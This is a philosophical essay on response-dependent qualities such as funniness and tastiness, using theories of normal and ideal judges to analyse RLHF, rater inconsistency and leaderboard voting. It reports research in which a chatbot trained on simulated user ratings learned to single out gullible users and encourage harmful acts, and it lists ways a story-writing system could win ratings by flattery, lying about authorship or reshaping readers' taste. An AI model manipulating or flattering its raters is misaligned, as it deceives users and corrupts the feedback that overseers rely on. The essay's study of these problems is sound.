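# Whose Reactions Decide Quality: Normal Conditions and Ideal Judges

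## How a reaction can make something good

A thing has a response-dependent quality because of the reactions it would produce in certain people under certain conditions. Being funny, tasty, fashionable or nauseating are plausible examples. Being square is not one, since a box keeps its four equal sides whatever anyone sees when they look at it. The philosopher Mark Johnston introduced the term in 1989, according to Pettit's *Response-Dependence Theories* (2005), but the contrast behind it is much older. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* credits John Locke with the classic names, "primary" for qualities such as shape and motion and "secondary" for qualities such as colour and taste.

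If people's reactions determine whether a thing has a quality, anyone who wants it to have that quality can try to change the people instead of the thing. A comedian, for example, can write better jokes or make sure the audience has been drinking. Whether the drinks make his act funnier depends on whose reactions count and what state those people must be in.

### The schema

Most accounts of response-dependent qualities share one form, called the schema from here on:

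*A thing has quality Q if and only if it would produce reaction R in judges J under conditions C.*

A judge here is any person, real or imagined, whose reaction counts. *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity* (Vallentyne, 1995) uses nearly the same form, with blanks for the kind of being, the conditions and the manner of response.

In the textbook case, a thing is red if and only if it would look red to people with ordinary eyesight in ordinary light. Hardly anyone disputes this choice of reaction, judges and conditions. A tomato that looks black under a green lamp isn't a counterexample, because the light isn't ordinary. Tasty is harder to define this way. The reaction is presumably pleasure in eating, though for many desserts it matters whether that means the first bite or the last. The judges might be whoever is at the table, or people who have eaten the dish many times.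 A heavy cold should disqualify a judge, but it's less obvious that hunger should, since hunger makes most food taste better. With funny, even the reaction is unclear, because people laugh from nerves or politeness, and some very funny books only make people smile.

Because the schema concerns how people *would* react, a joke that its author wrote down and locked in a drawer can be funny although nobody has read it. Hindriks (2006), in *Acceptance-dependence*, separates such cases from social facts that depend on reactions people actually have. Something is popular in a group only if many people in the group do like it. He also imagines a game in which a team scores whenever the referee calls a goal. If someone bribes the referee to call a goal, it still counts, because under those rules there is no further fact about the goal for her to get wrong. Judgments about what is funny or tasty seem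 to leave more room for error, and the schema has to allow for that error through its specification of the judges and conditions.

The schema needs limits on which judges and conditions can fill its blanks. Vallentyne asks the reader to imagine beings who, under suitable conditions, see all square things, and only those, as square. A thing is then square if and only if it would look square to them, so squareness fits the schema, and the same reasoning makes every other property fit too. He suggests admitting only judges who actually exist, or even only human ones. Pettit similarly limits the conditions, requiring that they can be specified without describing them as whatever conditions guarantee the reaction. That rules out the easiest definition of "normal", and a better one is hard to find.

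Even judges who meet every requirement may disagree. Vallentyne, whose example is moral wrongness, accepts that an action may be neither permissible nor impermissible if some qualified judges approve of it and others condemn it. He thinks this is tolerable as long as such cases are rare. They may not be rare when judges compare stories. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which trains language models on tasks without checkable answers, sampled verdicts on creative writing seven times to average out the noise, and attributes the remaining disagreement to genuine ambiguity about which piece was better.

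Philosophers have also used this form to explain value in general. Lewis (2009), in *Dispositional theories of value*, proposes, roughly, that values are whatever people like us would come to value under ideal conditions. He then has to fill in the schema's blanks by asking what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are.

### Evidence of quality, or quality itself

A proofreader who passes a page gives evidence that the spelling is right. The conventions of the language settle whether it is, and a better proofreader misses fewer mistakes. Diners who enjoy a meal seem to give more than evidence that it is good. Their enjoyment doesn't track a separate fact about the meal's quality; the meal's being good consists in their enjoying it, or in its being the kind of meal such diners would enjoy. Plato's *Euthyphro*, as retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has an early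 version of this contrast. Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious actions and no others. Socrates holds that the gods love the actions because they are pious, and Euthyphro that the actions are pious because the gods love them. Since both explanations fit the same pairing, merely observing that good films please the critics cannot show whether the critics detect the quality or confer it.

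Tampering with the judge does different damage in the two cases. If someone bribes a proofreader, the page still has its misspellings, and the author has only lost a source of information. But if a restaurant gets its diners drunk, they may enjoy a stew that they would have sent back sober. If a stew's quality consists in diners' enjoyment, there is no independent standard, like the proofreader's dictionary, to check their reactions against. One can say that the stew was good that night, or that drunkenness is the wrong condition for judging stew. The second answer sounds right, but it needs a reason, and "because the stew was bad" would be circular.

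Johnston himself raised an objection to the idea that reactions constitute qualities. A tomato looks red to people because it is red, and that seems a good causal explanation. But if being red is just being disposed to look red, the explanation is empty. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of teaching notes, treats the argument as convincing for anyone who accepts its premise that descriptions with equivalent meanings can replace one another inside an explanation. The notes also suggest that the objection doesn't apply to "nauseating", since a smell's being nauseating is not a real cause of anybody's nausea. Pettit prefers to reply that "red" may name the physical property, perhaps a pattern of reflected light, that causes things to look red, while the looks only explain how the word came to name that property. For stories, this would mean that readers' enjoyment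 picks out certain features of a text and that those features make it good. Tasty and funny are probably closer to nauseating than to red, though people do say that they laughed because the joke was funny, and that doesn't seem to be an empty explanation.

### Training a system on approval

Developers of AI systems now face an engineering version of the problem, because they train those systems on people's approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the process that Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare two language model outputs for the same request and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each output a score. Further training pushes the language model towards outputs with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where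 it started.

The scores come from a simple formula. If outputs A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being preferred, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every score would leave these chances the same. The formula has no term for the reason behind a preference. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone asks who the president of South Africa is; one model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa, and the person prefers the second answer. That preference is evidence of which answer is correct, like the proofreader's verdict, and a different vote would not have changed who held the office. The same formula applies to a pair of short stories, although there the preference may be the only thing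 that makes one better than the other.

Such a system has an incentive to influence the people who rate it, even if it has no wishes or plans, because training strengthens whatever raises its score. Training can strengthen correct answers this way, but it can also strengthen a confident tone that gets wrong answers past the raters. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) made this point early, arguing that without constraints on their behaviour, RLHF systems likely have an incentive to get approval by any means possible.

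In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. In one setting, the users came for something like therapy and expressed a strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most rated honest advice well, but a few, whose background descriptions marked them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when those few made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't estimate how often real people reward such treatment. It does show that this kind of training can teach a chatbot to identify poor judges without anyone instructing it to.

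The worry about real raters usually concerns sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its users and flattering them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the habit can arise in two stages. The reward model first learns from biased raters the rule of thumb that agreement is good, and training against that reward model then amplifies the habit. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the raters' bias in three collections of human preferences. They subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the less agreeable one from the share in which it was the more agreeable one. The margins were small, at 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

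The results also differed between collections. Where a user had made a moral or interpersonal claim that the researchers' automated grader marked as invalid, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like. It was minus 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study diverse values. The two collections contain different conversations as well as different people, so the difference in judges can't explain the whole gap. Still, whoever designs a collection of ratings chooses the judges and the conditions, probably without thinking of it that way, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference they measured depends partly on who is asked and what the task requires.

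### Five ways to please a reader

The example throughout is a system that writes short stories, where a story is good if readers enjoy it. A critic might well reject that stipulation, but it is close to what researchers do in practice. Open-ended stories have no correct answer to check against, so *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses upvotes from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction instead. A reward model trained on 43,827 pairs of stories agreed with the upvotes 78% of the time. For part of its training data, *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counts the story with more readers as the better one. Readership is a less direct measure of enjoyment than upvotes, since a person can presumably add to the count before finding out whether the story is any good.

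Suppose that readers rate their enjoyment of the system's stories at 6 out of 10, and that its operator wants 8. At least five routes lead there:

1. Write a better story. The system changes the words on the page, so that the same readers in the same state enjoy them more.
2. Lie about its author. The system tells readers that a famous novelist wrote it.
3. Flatter the reader. The system remarks, before the first line, on how rare it is to meet somebody with such an ear for prose.
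4. Serve drinks first.
5. Reshape the reader's taste over months. The system supplies a steady diet of one kind of story, until the reader enjoys the kind that it produces most easily.

A system that only produces text can lie and flatter by itself, but it needs a host to serve the drinks. The last route, slow reshaping, takes time, and Williams and colleagues point out that the training methods of 2024 maximized only short-term outcomes, which would give it little direct reward.

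Judge manipulation is producing a judge's reaction through something other than the features of the thing being judged. Unlike manipulation in the everyday sense, it includes drinks that a kind host pours openly and excludes a twist ending, because misleading the reader is part of the story. Fein and colleagues read fifty pairs from their collection and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist. The definition follows Vallentyne's principle that a reaction must respond to some attribute of the object and not merely to its surroundings, because otherwise the quality would not depend on anything about the object.

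People dispute what a reaction is "meant to be about", and the principle doesn't settle it. Fein and colleagues had to take a position to clean their data. Older stories have had longer to gather upvotes, so the team kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. Few people would object to that. The winning story was also the longer one in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. Without that step, their reward model strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Those readers may have been rewarding mere length, but they may also have liked having more of a good thing, in which case the cleaning threw away a real feature of the stories.

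The same doubt applies to the system's routes. If enjoyment of a story should concern the text alone, even a true remark about the author misleads readers, yet plenty of people think that a war memoir owes some of its quality to the writer's having been there. Flattery can also be part of the text, as in a detective story that lets the reader guess the murderer one page early. And after the system has spent months reshaping the reader, the reader's pleasure does respond to the words on the page, which is all that Vallentyne's principle requires. Anyone who specifies the schema's judges and conditions therefore has to decide which of the five count.

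## The reactions of actual users

The simplest way to fill in the schema is to count the reactions of all actual users, whatever their condition. A story is good if the people who read it enjoy it, and a chatbot's answer is good if the person who asked for it approves, even if that person is tired, misinformed or drunk. On this view, all five ways of getting from 6 out of 10 to 8 make the stories better, including giving readers drinks.

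The view still has several advantages despite this objection. It doesn't set anyone's judgment above the user's. Any stricter account implies that some of what people enjoy isn't good, and those people can reasonably ask who gets to decide that. The view also relies on reactions that a developer can collect and count, whereas an ideal reader is hypothetical. And users know things that critics don't, such as whether they wanted a story to grip them or to help them fall asleep.

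One worry is that the view turns quality into popularity, since popularity consists in people's actual reactions. Yet "it's popular, but it isn't good" doesn't sound like a contradiction. A defender can reply that the speaker is only reporting their own dislike, but that doesn't quite work, because people also say it about things they love.

A second worry concerns the supposed strength of the view, that reactions are there to be measured.

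### Ratings without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers from people who have no opinion but reply anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the data behind RLHF may have the same defect, especially where raters judge values rather than plain differences in quality. They place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about what the rater values, through preferences constructed on the spot, to genuine preferences. They treat measurement failures as a separate category.

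Their diagnostics all test for consistency. A rater with a real preference should score the same item similarly on another day, with equivalent wording or in a different order, and should take similar positions on items that involve the same value. But if one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will look consistent, so these checks will miss the difference.

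The researchers tried the checks on PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, a dataset of scores from 0 to 100 for how harmful a request is. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which a person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same answer from the same model to the same prompt. They sorted these cases as follows.

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested handling |
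|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement failure | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
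| Genuine but unsettled | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person got 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The researchers picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the table illustrates unstable ratings but doesn't show how common they are. The sorting also depends partly on the content. A greeting, for example, counts as a non-attitude partly because it contains so little to have an attitude about.

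To measure how common inconsistent scoring is, Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same person gave to similar items. The typical PluriHarms rater gave scores 15 or more points apart on 37% of these pairs, and the typical PRISM rater did so on 56%. The PluriHarms figure overstates the inconsistency, since four of its seven pairs of requests differed in meaning and a careful rater should score those differently. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

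The paper's headline claim is that filtering out the most inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by more than 13 points. Both numbers look inflated. The 13.19-point figure is the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent half of raters and the less consistent half, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. For the flips, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the consistent half, and 11 changed when they drew only from the inconsistent half. Together, these 28 changes are about 18.6% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If that is where the figure comes from, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped only about 11% of verdicts.

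The more consistent raters also judged requests more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between a person's inconsistency and their average harm rating. But the inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary within one theme, such as self-harm, relative to random groups of prompts. Someone who gives every self-harm request a 90 counts as consistent, while someone who carefully separates mild requests from grave ones may not. For that reason alone, I would expect stricter raters to score as more consistent.

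Even with these discounts, the view that actual reactions settle quality has a problem. If the same person gave the greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, it's unclear what its quality is for that person. A defender of the view can average over occasions, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks one answer 75% of the time has a weak preference for it. Averaging is less convincing when the person has no preference, or when the scores change with the wording of a request even though its meaning stays the same.

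### What the interface adds

People who design the rating screen can also influence the ratings deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The raters then compared short stretches of driving. The comparisons can be hard to judge, because a vehicle that detours for a coin may have more points so far than one that sensibly heads for the goal.

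Raters' choices shifted towards the higher points total when the screen displayed each stretch of play's total, and towards better play when it displayed how far each stretch fell short of the best possible play, though nobody had told them to use the numbers. Both effects were statistically significant, with about 40 people in each group. Training people to apply one of the two standards also worked, in groups of ten, but only the training on points totals carried over to a different game. Rewording the question had a significant effect for only some standards and settings.

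Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this influence as a way to improve the data, and in their driving game it can be. They wrote the scoring rules, so they could check whether a system trained on the steered choices drove better. It often did, though choices from people trained on points totals gave comparatively poor results. Short stories have no scoring rules. Suppose a website displayed the number of plot twists beside each story and the votes shifted. Someone who holds that actual votes settle quality couldn't say whether the display had helped readers judge or had distracted them. They would have to accept the votes from before and after the change as correct, each for its own version of the page.

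### Leaderboards

Public voting leaderboards come closest to putting the view into practice. On LMArena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site fits essentially the formula from the previous section to all the votes, giving each model one score, and ranks the models by score. Since 2025 its default ranking of text models has also corrected the scores for the length and formatting of answers. Apart from that correction, being better on the leaderboard means winning more votes.

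In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had scored 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard, which put it in second place. The model on the leaderboard was an "experimental" version that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. Its answers tended to be long, chatty and full of emoji. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customized for human preference. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its policies. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

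People had two complaints about this. The first was mislabelling, since voters had judged one model and the public received another. Anyone can object to that. The second was that Meta had tuned a model to win votes. Someone who thinks actual users' reactions decide quality can't object to this, because if votes define quality, tuning for votes is just improving the model. Those who felt that the entry had gamed the leaderboard must think that voters were rewarding the wrong features, or that a visitor's reaction to a single answer is a poor guide to what a model is like to work with. I think both are true, but either one requires some standard besides the votes.

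### Clicks and stated wants

The discussion so far has assumed that a user has one reaction at a time. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan dropped that assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). In their model, users have both impulsive and reflective preferences. The reflective preferences determine whether a person opens an app, but the impulsive ones can keep the person scrolling, and the platform observes only the scrolling.

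A simplified version with invented numbers shows the trouble. Suppose someone opens a video app for five videos they want, each worth one point more to them than whatever else they would be doing. After the fifth video, and after each further one, they watch another with probability *p*, and each of these extra videos leaves them one point worse off. The expected number of extra videos is *p* / (1 − *p*), which is one for a mild app with *p* = 0.5 and nine for a more compulsive app with *p* = 0.9. On average, the mild app gets six views and leaves its user four points better off, while the compulsive app gets 14 views and leaves its user four points worse off. A developer who went by views would pick the compulsive app, though a user who foresaw this would do best never to open it.

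Counting users' actual reactions doesn't help when someone clicks on something and later regrets it, because the click and the regret are both actual reactions. Siding with the reflective preference seems sensible, but it means trusting the user's calmer judgment over their reaction in the moment, which is already a small step from the actual user towards a better judge.

What people say they want isn't necessarily better evidence either. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 written answers from PRISM in which participants described how an AI system should behave. The most common request was truthfulness, which 49% of respondents asked for. In a random sample of 50 conversations from the same dataset, the researchers found two in which the person chose the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are very little evidence, and they may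 not show conflicting preferences, since the people may not have noticed the errors. The written answers averaged 40 words, in a survey of about 20 questions that took a median of 13 minutes, so some of them may be non-attitudes too.

### When users disagree

Respondents also agree less about truthfulness than it first appears. Some wanted a model to cite expert consensus, others wanted all sides so that they could decide for themselves, and a few wanted knowledge even where it was unpopular, or objected to political correctness getting in its way. The disagreement is obvious on other questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 131 people wanted a model to seem human, 76 wanted it not to, and 22 had mixed feelings. They also found that 106 people favored safety restrictions, 38 opposed them and 18 had mixed views. These counts are uncertain, because two human coders reached only moderate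 agreement, but no plausible recoding would make the respondents agree. If all of them are judges, the schema assigns no single quality to a chatbot that seems human.

The philosopher Andy Egan (2012) explains in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* why the natural response, that quality is relative to each user, is harder to defend than it sounds. Suppose that being good means being disposed to please *us*. If that requires pleasing everyone, then probably nothing is good, and everybody who has ever called something good was mistaken. If it means pleasing the speaker, then things are only good for me or good for you. When Ann says that Vegemite is tasty and Ben says that it isn't, they disagree no more than if she had said "I'm left-handed" and he had said "I'm not". *Relativism and Disagreement* identifies this loss of disagreement as the relativist's central objection to such theories.

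Egan's solution concerns what kind of belief Ann has. Most beliefs are about what the world is like, but some are about the believer's own place in it. A lost walker can know every fact on the map and still not know "I am *here*". Philosophers call these beliefs *de se*, meaning "about oneself". *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?* (Egan 2021) uses the example of Vegemite. To accept that Vegemite is tasty is to attribute to oneself something like a disposition to enjoy it. Ann does so correctly, and Ben correctly refuses. But Ann accepts the same thing that Ben rejects, so they share a subject, and nobody could consistently hold both opinions. The drawback is that tastiness is no longer a property out in the world, and no fact about the jar makes Ann's belief true for everybody.

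Philosophers dispute whether two people can really disagree without either being wrong. Crispin Wright, who has defended the idea, concedes that most theorists have come to reject it as incoherent. Baker, in *The Limits of Faultless Disagreement*, objects that relativists struggle to explain why such disagreement has limits. For example, if someone sincerely prefers a shopping list to *Middlemarch* as a piece of fiction, most people will think something has gone wrong with the reader. Egan faults the good-for-me theory because the same content can be a value judgment from one speaker and a plain report from another. Jabbari, Javadi and Legenhausen (2022), in *Relativism of Values and De Se Attitudes*, argue that his own view has the same defect, and that any escape he finds would also be open to his rivals.

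For a system that writes stories, good-for-Ann may be all anyone needs, since it can write one story for Ann and another for Ben. Safety restrictions are harder because one user's settings can harm third parties, and some respondents wanted restrictions to protect them. Egan's version helps explain why disagreement over these restrictions is a real dispute, but it doesn't settle who should get their way.

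Relativism also fills only one of the schema's blanks. It says that Ann is the judge of what is good for Ann. But she is attributing a disposition to herself, and dispositions show themselves only in some circumstances. If she finds a story dull when she has a headache, or loves it after the system's free drinks, she may be wrong about her own taste. To allow for such mistakes, even a relativist has to specify the conditions in which Ann's reactions count.

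## What makes conditions normal

Almost anyone would discount Ann's verdict on a story she read with a headache, because a headache isn't a normal condition for reading stories. It is harder to say what "normal" means here without defining it as "the conditions in which Ann gets it right".

Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, distinguishes the claim that "blue" applies to things that look blue to people from the claim that it applies to things that look blue to people in normal conditions. On the second claim, anything that looks blue in normal conditions is blue, which rules out error in those conditions. Shape is different, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, because a belief that a surface is square can be false even if someone forms it in the best possible conditions.

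If a quality is response-dependent, any condition included in the definition of "normal" makes the reactions it produces correct. Suppose it counts as normal for a reader to have just been told that she has a rare ear for prose. Then any story she enjoys in that state is good, whatever the words on the page. She can still be mistaken about whether her conditions are normal, but that's little help until someone has defined normal conditions.

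### Three definitions that don't work

On the easiest definition, normal conditions are whatever conditions it takes for people's reactions to be correct. But this makes the schema true of everything. A jar contains 412 beans if and only if people would judge that it contains 412 beans under whatever conditions it takes to judge the number correctly. That's true, but nobody's judgment makes the number 412. Since the schema fits beans as well as jokes, it can't show that people's reactions decide whether a joke is funny.

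According to Hindriks, the philosopher Crispin Wright asks for a "substantial" description of normal conditions, one that explains what gives a judgment its authority. In *Realism, Projectivism and Response-Dependence*, Norris (2002) doubts that Wright's approach can provide one. He argues that it tends to reduce to the tautology that the best judgment can't diverge from the truth, because "best" already means "made in conditions that guarantee the truth".

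A definition of normal conditions can be empty in a way that is hard to spot. Jaffro's example is a theory on which a thing is funny if it amuses people in normal conditions, and normal conditions include having a sense of the comic. A sense of the comic is the ability to find funny things funny, so the theory relies on what it was supposed to explain. Jaffro distinguishes this from the harmless repetition in "a thing is funny if and only if people in the right conditions find it funny", which only states how being funny and being found funny are connected. Instructions for hired raters can be empty in the same way. Anyone can check whether a rater followed "Read both stories to the end before choosing", but "use raters with good taste in fiction" is empty without a separate test of good taste.

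A second way to define normal conditions is with a fixed list, such as no fever, no headache, no coloured light and no bribes. This definition isn't empty, because each item is specific, but it doesn't allow us to discover that a condition is missing from the list. People had used the word "red" for centuries before the chemist John Dalton gave one of the first careful accounts of colour blindness, his own, in 1794. If the meaning of "red" had included a complete list of bad conditions, adding colour blindness would have changed the word's meaning. It seems much more natural to say that Dalton discovered something about who can see red.

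A list also doesn't explain why its items are on it. Hauska (2008), in *Dispositions and normal conditions*, finds a related problem in the debate about dispositions, such as being poisonous. On a first attempt at a definition, a substance is poisonous if swallowing it would do harm. But doctors treat methanol poisoning with ethanol, which keeps the body from turning methanol into something worse, so a person who swallows both may come to little harm even though methanol is poisonous. Some philosophers respond that a poisonous substance only has to do harm in normal conditions. Hauska argues that this response works only for someone who can already describe the interfering factors specifically, and he therefore questions how useful it is. He is less bothered that the list might be very long, because a property with too many exceptions might stop interesting people but could still be perfectly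 real.

The third candidate is statistical, and defines normal conditions as those that people are usually in. Jaffro reports that some philosophers prefer this reading to a normative one, on which normal conditions are those in which people's reactions deserve trust. The statistical reading has the great advantage that we can find out which conditions are normal by counting. But common conditions can be bad for judging. If a town has yellow street lamps and its residents work nights, they see most cars under yellow light, but this doesn't change the cars' colours. The best conditions can also be rare, such as a quiet room and a free afternoon for reading a long novel.

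A worse weakness of the statistical reading is that someone who wants to manipulate the judges can change which conditions count as normal. A company whose chatbot flatters every user can make flattery the usual condition by attracting enough users, and a reader who had not been flattered would then count as abnormal.

The normative reading avoids this, but it needs to explain why some reactions deserve trust. King (2023), in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, similarly distinguishes theories about how people would respond from theories about which responses are fitting. She argues that the fittingness theories have advantages but also problems of their own. One obvious difficulty is that "amusement is the fitting response to it" means nearly the same as "it's funny", so the account again risks being empty.

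### Pettit's account

A better definition has to describe normal conditions without mentioning correct reactions, and leave room for people to discover new bad factors. It also has to explain why anyone should distrust reactions that bad factors produce. And it should fit the fact that nearly everybody uses words like "red" and "funny" competently without ever having thought about normal conditions.

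Pettit (1999), in *A Theory of Normal and Ideal Conditions*, tries to do all this with a single account, meant to cover colours as well as the aesthetic, moral and other concepts that philosophers have tried to fit into the schema.

He first separates two ways a judge can fall short. A perturbing factor, such as a fever, a coloured lamp or partiality, distorts a reaction. A limiting factor is something the judge lacks, such as information, experience or skill. A reader with toothache is perturbed, and a reader is limited if she misses the jokes in a political satire because she has never heard of the politicians. Conditions are normal if they are free of perturbing factors and ideal if they are free of limiting factors as well. For "red", normal conditions seem to be enough, since nobody needs training to see that a tomato is red. Satire probably needs conditions closer to ideal.

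This doesn't yet say what makes a factor perturbing or limiting. Pettit's answer comes from how people already handle their differences, and it has three elements:

1. People react spontaneously. They look at a car and call it red, without consulting a theory of lighting.
2. They hesitate when reactions differ. If Ann calls the car red and Ben calls it grey, or if Ann called it red yesterday and grey today, they don't just note both verdicts and move on. They take the difference as a sign that something has interfered.
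3. They search for an explanation. They look for some factor that was present for one reaction and absent for the other, and if they find one, they discount the reaction that it affected.

A low-pressure sodium lamp, the deep yellow kind once common over roads, gives off almost all its light at one wavelength, around 589 nanometres. Surfaces under it differ in brightness but hardly at all in colour. Suppose Ben saw the car as grey in a car park lit by these lamps, and Ann saw it as red at noon. If they swap places, Ann sees grey and Ben sees red, so the difference comes from the lighting and not from their eyes.

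That still leaves open why they should discount the lamp instead of the sun. On Pettit's account, a factor is unfavourable if discounting it would maximize expected long-run agreement. In an invented example, people see the car in noon sun, under cloud, by a north-facing window, under an office ceiling lamp and under a sodium lamp. It looks grey under the sodium lamp and red in the other four lights. If each look is equally likely to come from any of the five lights, the chance that two random looks agree is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. If people discount what they see under the sodium lamp, the chance rises to 100%. If they discount what they see at noon instead, it falls to 62.5%, because grey now makes up a quarter of the remaining looks.

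The words "expected" and "long-run" matter because it's often easy to end one argument in a way that causes more later. Ben could agree to defer to Ann whenever they differ, and that would settle their argument about the colour of this car. But it wouldn't help him agree with a stranger, whereas discounting how things look under sodium light would.

Partiality works the same way, though no instrument detects it. At a school concert, twenty parents might each think that their own child played best. If everyone ignores each parent's opinion of their own child, the remaining opinions may well agree. The pattern of disagreement is evidence of partiality. One of the parents may still be right about her child. Her opinion gets no weight, but the others can still agree with it.

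The account avoids the three bad definitions fairly neatly. It describes conditions by their effect on agreement, not by whether they produce the right answer, so it isn't a whatever-it-takes definition. People can discover that a new kind of lamp or illness is a perturbing factor without changing what their words mean. And a condition can be common and still be unfavourable, as long as some people are sometimes free of it. The account also suggests why a feverish person has reason to accept that her reactions don't count, because she already discounts other people's reactions under perturbing conditions, and her own on other days. David Hume thought any sensible person with a fever would accept this about flavours.

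Limiting factors need a slightly different argument. Novices and experienced readers disagree about satire, and excluding either group would increase agreement. But novices who learn about the politicians being satirized tend to adopt the experienced readers' view, while experienced readers can't easily return to the novices' view. Over the long run, discounting ignorance should therefore produce more agreement than discounting knowledge. This argument assumes that learning moves people toward the same view, which is plausible for getting a joke and less so for preferring one comedian to another.

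The rule for perturbing factors has a gap too. If people discounted what they saw in every light except sodium, they would also agree 100% of the time, because every car would look some shade of grey. One could add that people should discount as little as possible, or keep the conditions in which they can tell the most things apart. Both additions seem reasonable, but neither follows from the aim of agreement alone.

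### Detectors and referees

Pettit excludes verdicts that a convention makes final. Hindriks imagines a game in which a goal is whatever the referee calls a goal. The three elements play no role in that game, because spectators who disagree with the call have no reason to search for a perturbing factor when finding one wouldn't change the score. In the practice Pettit describes, every reaction is provisional. Ann's seeing the car as red is good evidence of how it looks in normal conditions, and she will withdraw her verdict if she learns about the lamp. She is detecting a fact, even though it is a fact about people's reactions.

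It isn't obvious whether a hired rater is a referee or a detector. In training, the rater works much like a referee, since a choice made out of boredom changes the reward model as much as one she thought about for ten minutes. But researchers who screen out unreliable ratings, as Ghafouri and colleagues propose, treat the rater as a detector. Screening makes sense only if a rating can be wrong about something, whereas a call by the referee in Hindriks's game wouldn't count as a failed measurement.

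Hindriks also describes an office between the two. On his analysis, an American law is constitutional if and only if it doesn't conflict with the constitution and the Supreme Court hasn't declared it unconstitutional in normal conditions. Where the constitution's text is clear, it determines whether a law is constitutional, and the court is supposed to track that. Where the text is indeterminate, the court's actual ruling settles the question, provided the justices considered all the relevant information, took due care and took no bribes. A new interpretation must also fit society's attitudes in some way. These conditions limit which rulings the court can make but still leave it a choice.

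Norris worries about giving a court this much power. He uses the disputed election of George W. Bush to argue that a response-dependent approach to law leaves people no standard of justice to appeal to above the highest existing authority. Hindriks's version is less open to this objection, because a law can be unconstitutional even if the court has let it through, and a ruling obtained by bribery has no force.

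Many rating jobs resemble a court's work more than a referee's or a detector's. Written guidelines settle some cases, such as an answer that gets the president's name wrong, and leave others to the rater, such as which of two correct answers has the better tone. When a system gets a high rating through flattery, the status of that rating depends on the rater's role. If she is a referee, the rating stands. If she is a detector, it is a false reading, like Ben's grey car. If she is like a court, her ruling is void wherever she had a real choice, and where the guidelines were clear, the flattery shouldn't have affected it. Developers who want to say that flattery doesn't count therefore can't treat their raters as referees, even though training uses every rating as if it were final.

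### Conditions that are equally ordinary

The philosopher C. L. Hardin raised a problem for the idea of normal conditions for colour: the same object looks different in different ordinary conditions. Hardin (1984) explains in *Are 'Scientific' Objects Coloured?* that a colour has three dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. Calling a leaf green allows a wide range on all three, and the leaf's appearance varies within that range from one ordinary condition to another.

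Two grey squares can reflect the same amount of light, but *Into the Rabbit Hole* shows that one printed on a pale background looks darker than one printed on a dark background. Neither background is strange. Lighting causes the same problem, since two fabrics can match in a shop and clash in the street. People with seemingly normal eyesight also pick surprisingly different chips when researchers ask them to choose the purely blue one from a range running from greenish blue to reddish blue.

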